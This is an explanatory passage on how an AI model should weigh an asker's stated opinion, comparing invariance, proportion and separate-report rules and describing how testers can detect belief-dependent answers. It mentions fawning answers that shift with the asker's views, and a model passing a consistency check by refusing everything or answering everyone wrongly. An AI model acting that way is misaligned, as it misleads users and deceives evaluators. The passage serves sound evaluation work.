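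An asker thinks that eating meat is wrong and asks a model whether it is. To apply the proportion rule, the model would have to know how much more likely she is to think this if it is true than if it is false. Nobody has a record of how accurate people are on contested moral questions, and some philosophers deny that these questions have correct answers. Even if moral opinions are evidence, millions of people have already given theirs, so one more should make almost no difference.

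The invariance rule is easier to apply. By default, OpenAI wants its assistant to present the relevant context on questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that slavery is wrong. Either policy satisfies the rule if the model treats every asker the same way. A neutral answer can still slant towards the asker through its choice of arguments, so the model has to keep the arguments balanced. When the model declines to give a moral verdict, a separate report adds nothing to the verdict, but it can help with factual matters, such as how farms treat animals, if the asker works on a farm.

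Defenders of the proportion rule can point out that an asker's values matter when she wants to know what she should do. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong should get different advice about dinner. But her values are then part of the question, and the model can take them into account without treating them as evidence that she is right. Similarly, OpenAI allows the assistant to argue for taxes when a user says taxes are bad and asks it to change her mind, which is a request for one side of the argument.

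### Checking whether a model complies

A tester can check all three rules by asking the same question in three conversations. The asker has no opinion in the first, thinks the claim is true in the second, and thinks it is false in the third. The table gives the probability of closure that a model should report under each rule, using the earlier example of the market that is 90 percent likely to be closed, with an asker who is right 70 percent of the time.

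| Rule | She gives no opinion | She thinks it is closed | She thinks it is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Proportion | 90% | 95% | 79% |
| Separate report | 90% | 90%, then 95% with her view | 90%, then 79% with her view |

A tester needs to know how reliable the asker is to test the proportion rule, so it helps to use invented askers with a stated record. The separate-report rule is easier to test. The model's first figure should be the same in every conversation, and its second should follow from the first and the assumed reliability stated in its answer. A tester can check both without knowing whether the market is open.

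A model's answers also vary when the question stays the same. The tester should therefore repeat each version and check whether answers differ more between leanings than between repeats. If a model says "yes" about half the time, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes roughly 1,600 independent answers for each leaning, by the usual statistical standards.

OpenAI's own compliance test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), uses 596 short conversations, each with a note on what compliance means in that case. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't account for how important or common each case is.

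Scoring replies one at a time can catch an answer that is plainly false or fawning, but it can easily miss an answer that changes with what the asker appears to believe, because each of the fasting replies might look accurate by itself. OpenAI could test for this by showing the grader both replies and asking whether they support the same conclusion with the same confidence, much as its Mike and Maria example compares two marks for the same proof.

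A model could pass this check by refusing every question, by giving everyone the same wrong answer, or by ignoring people who know more than it does. The tester therefore needs some questions with known answers, and some conversations in which the asker has a verified record or offers real evidence. A model that follows the separate-report rule should keep its first figure when the asker offers only an opinion, whoever she is, and change it when she offers evidence.
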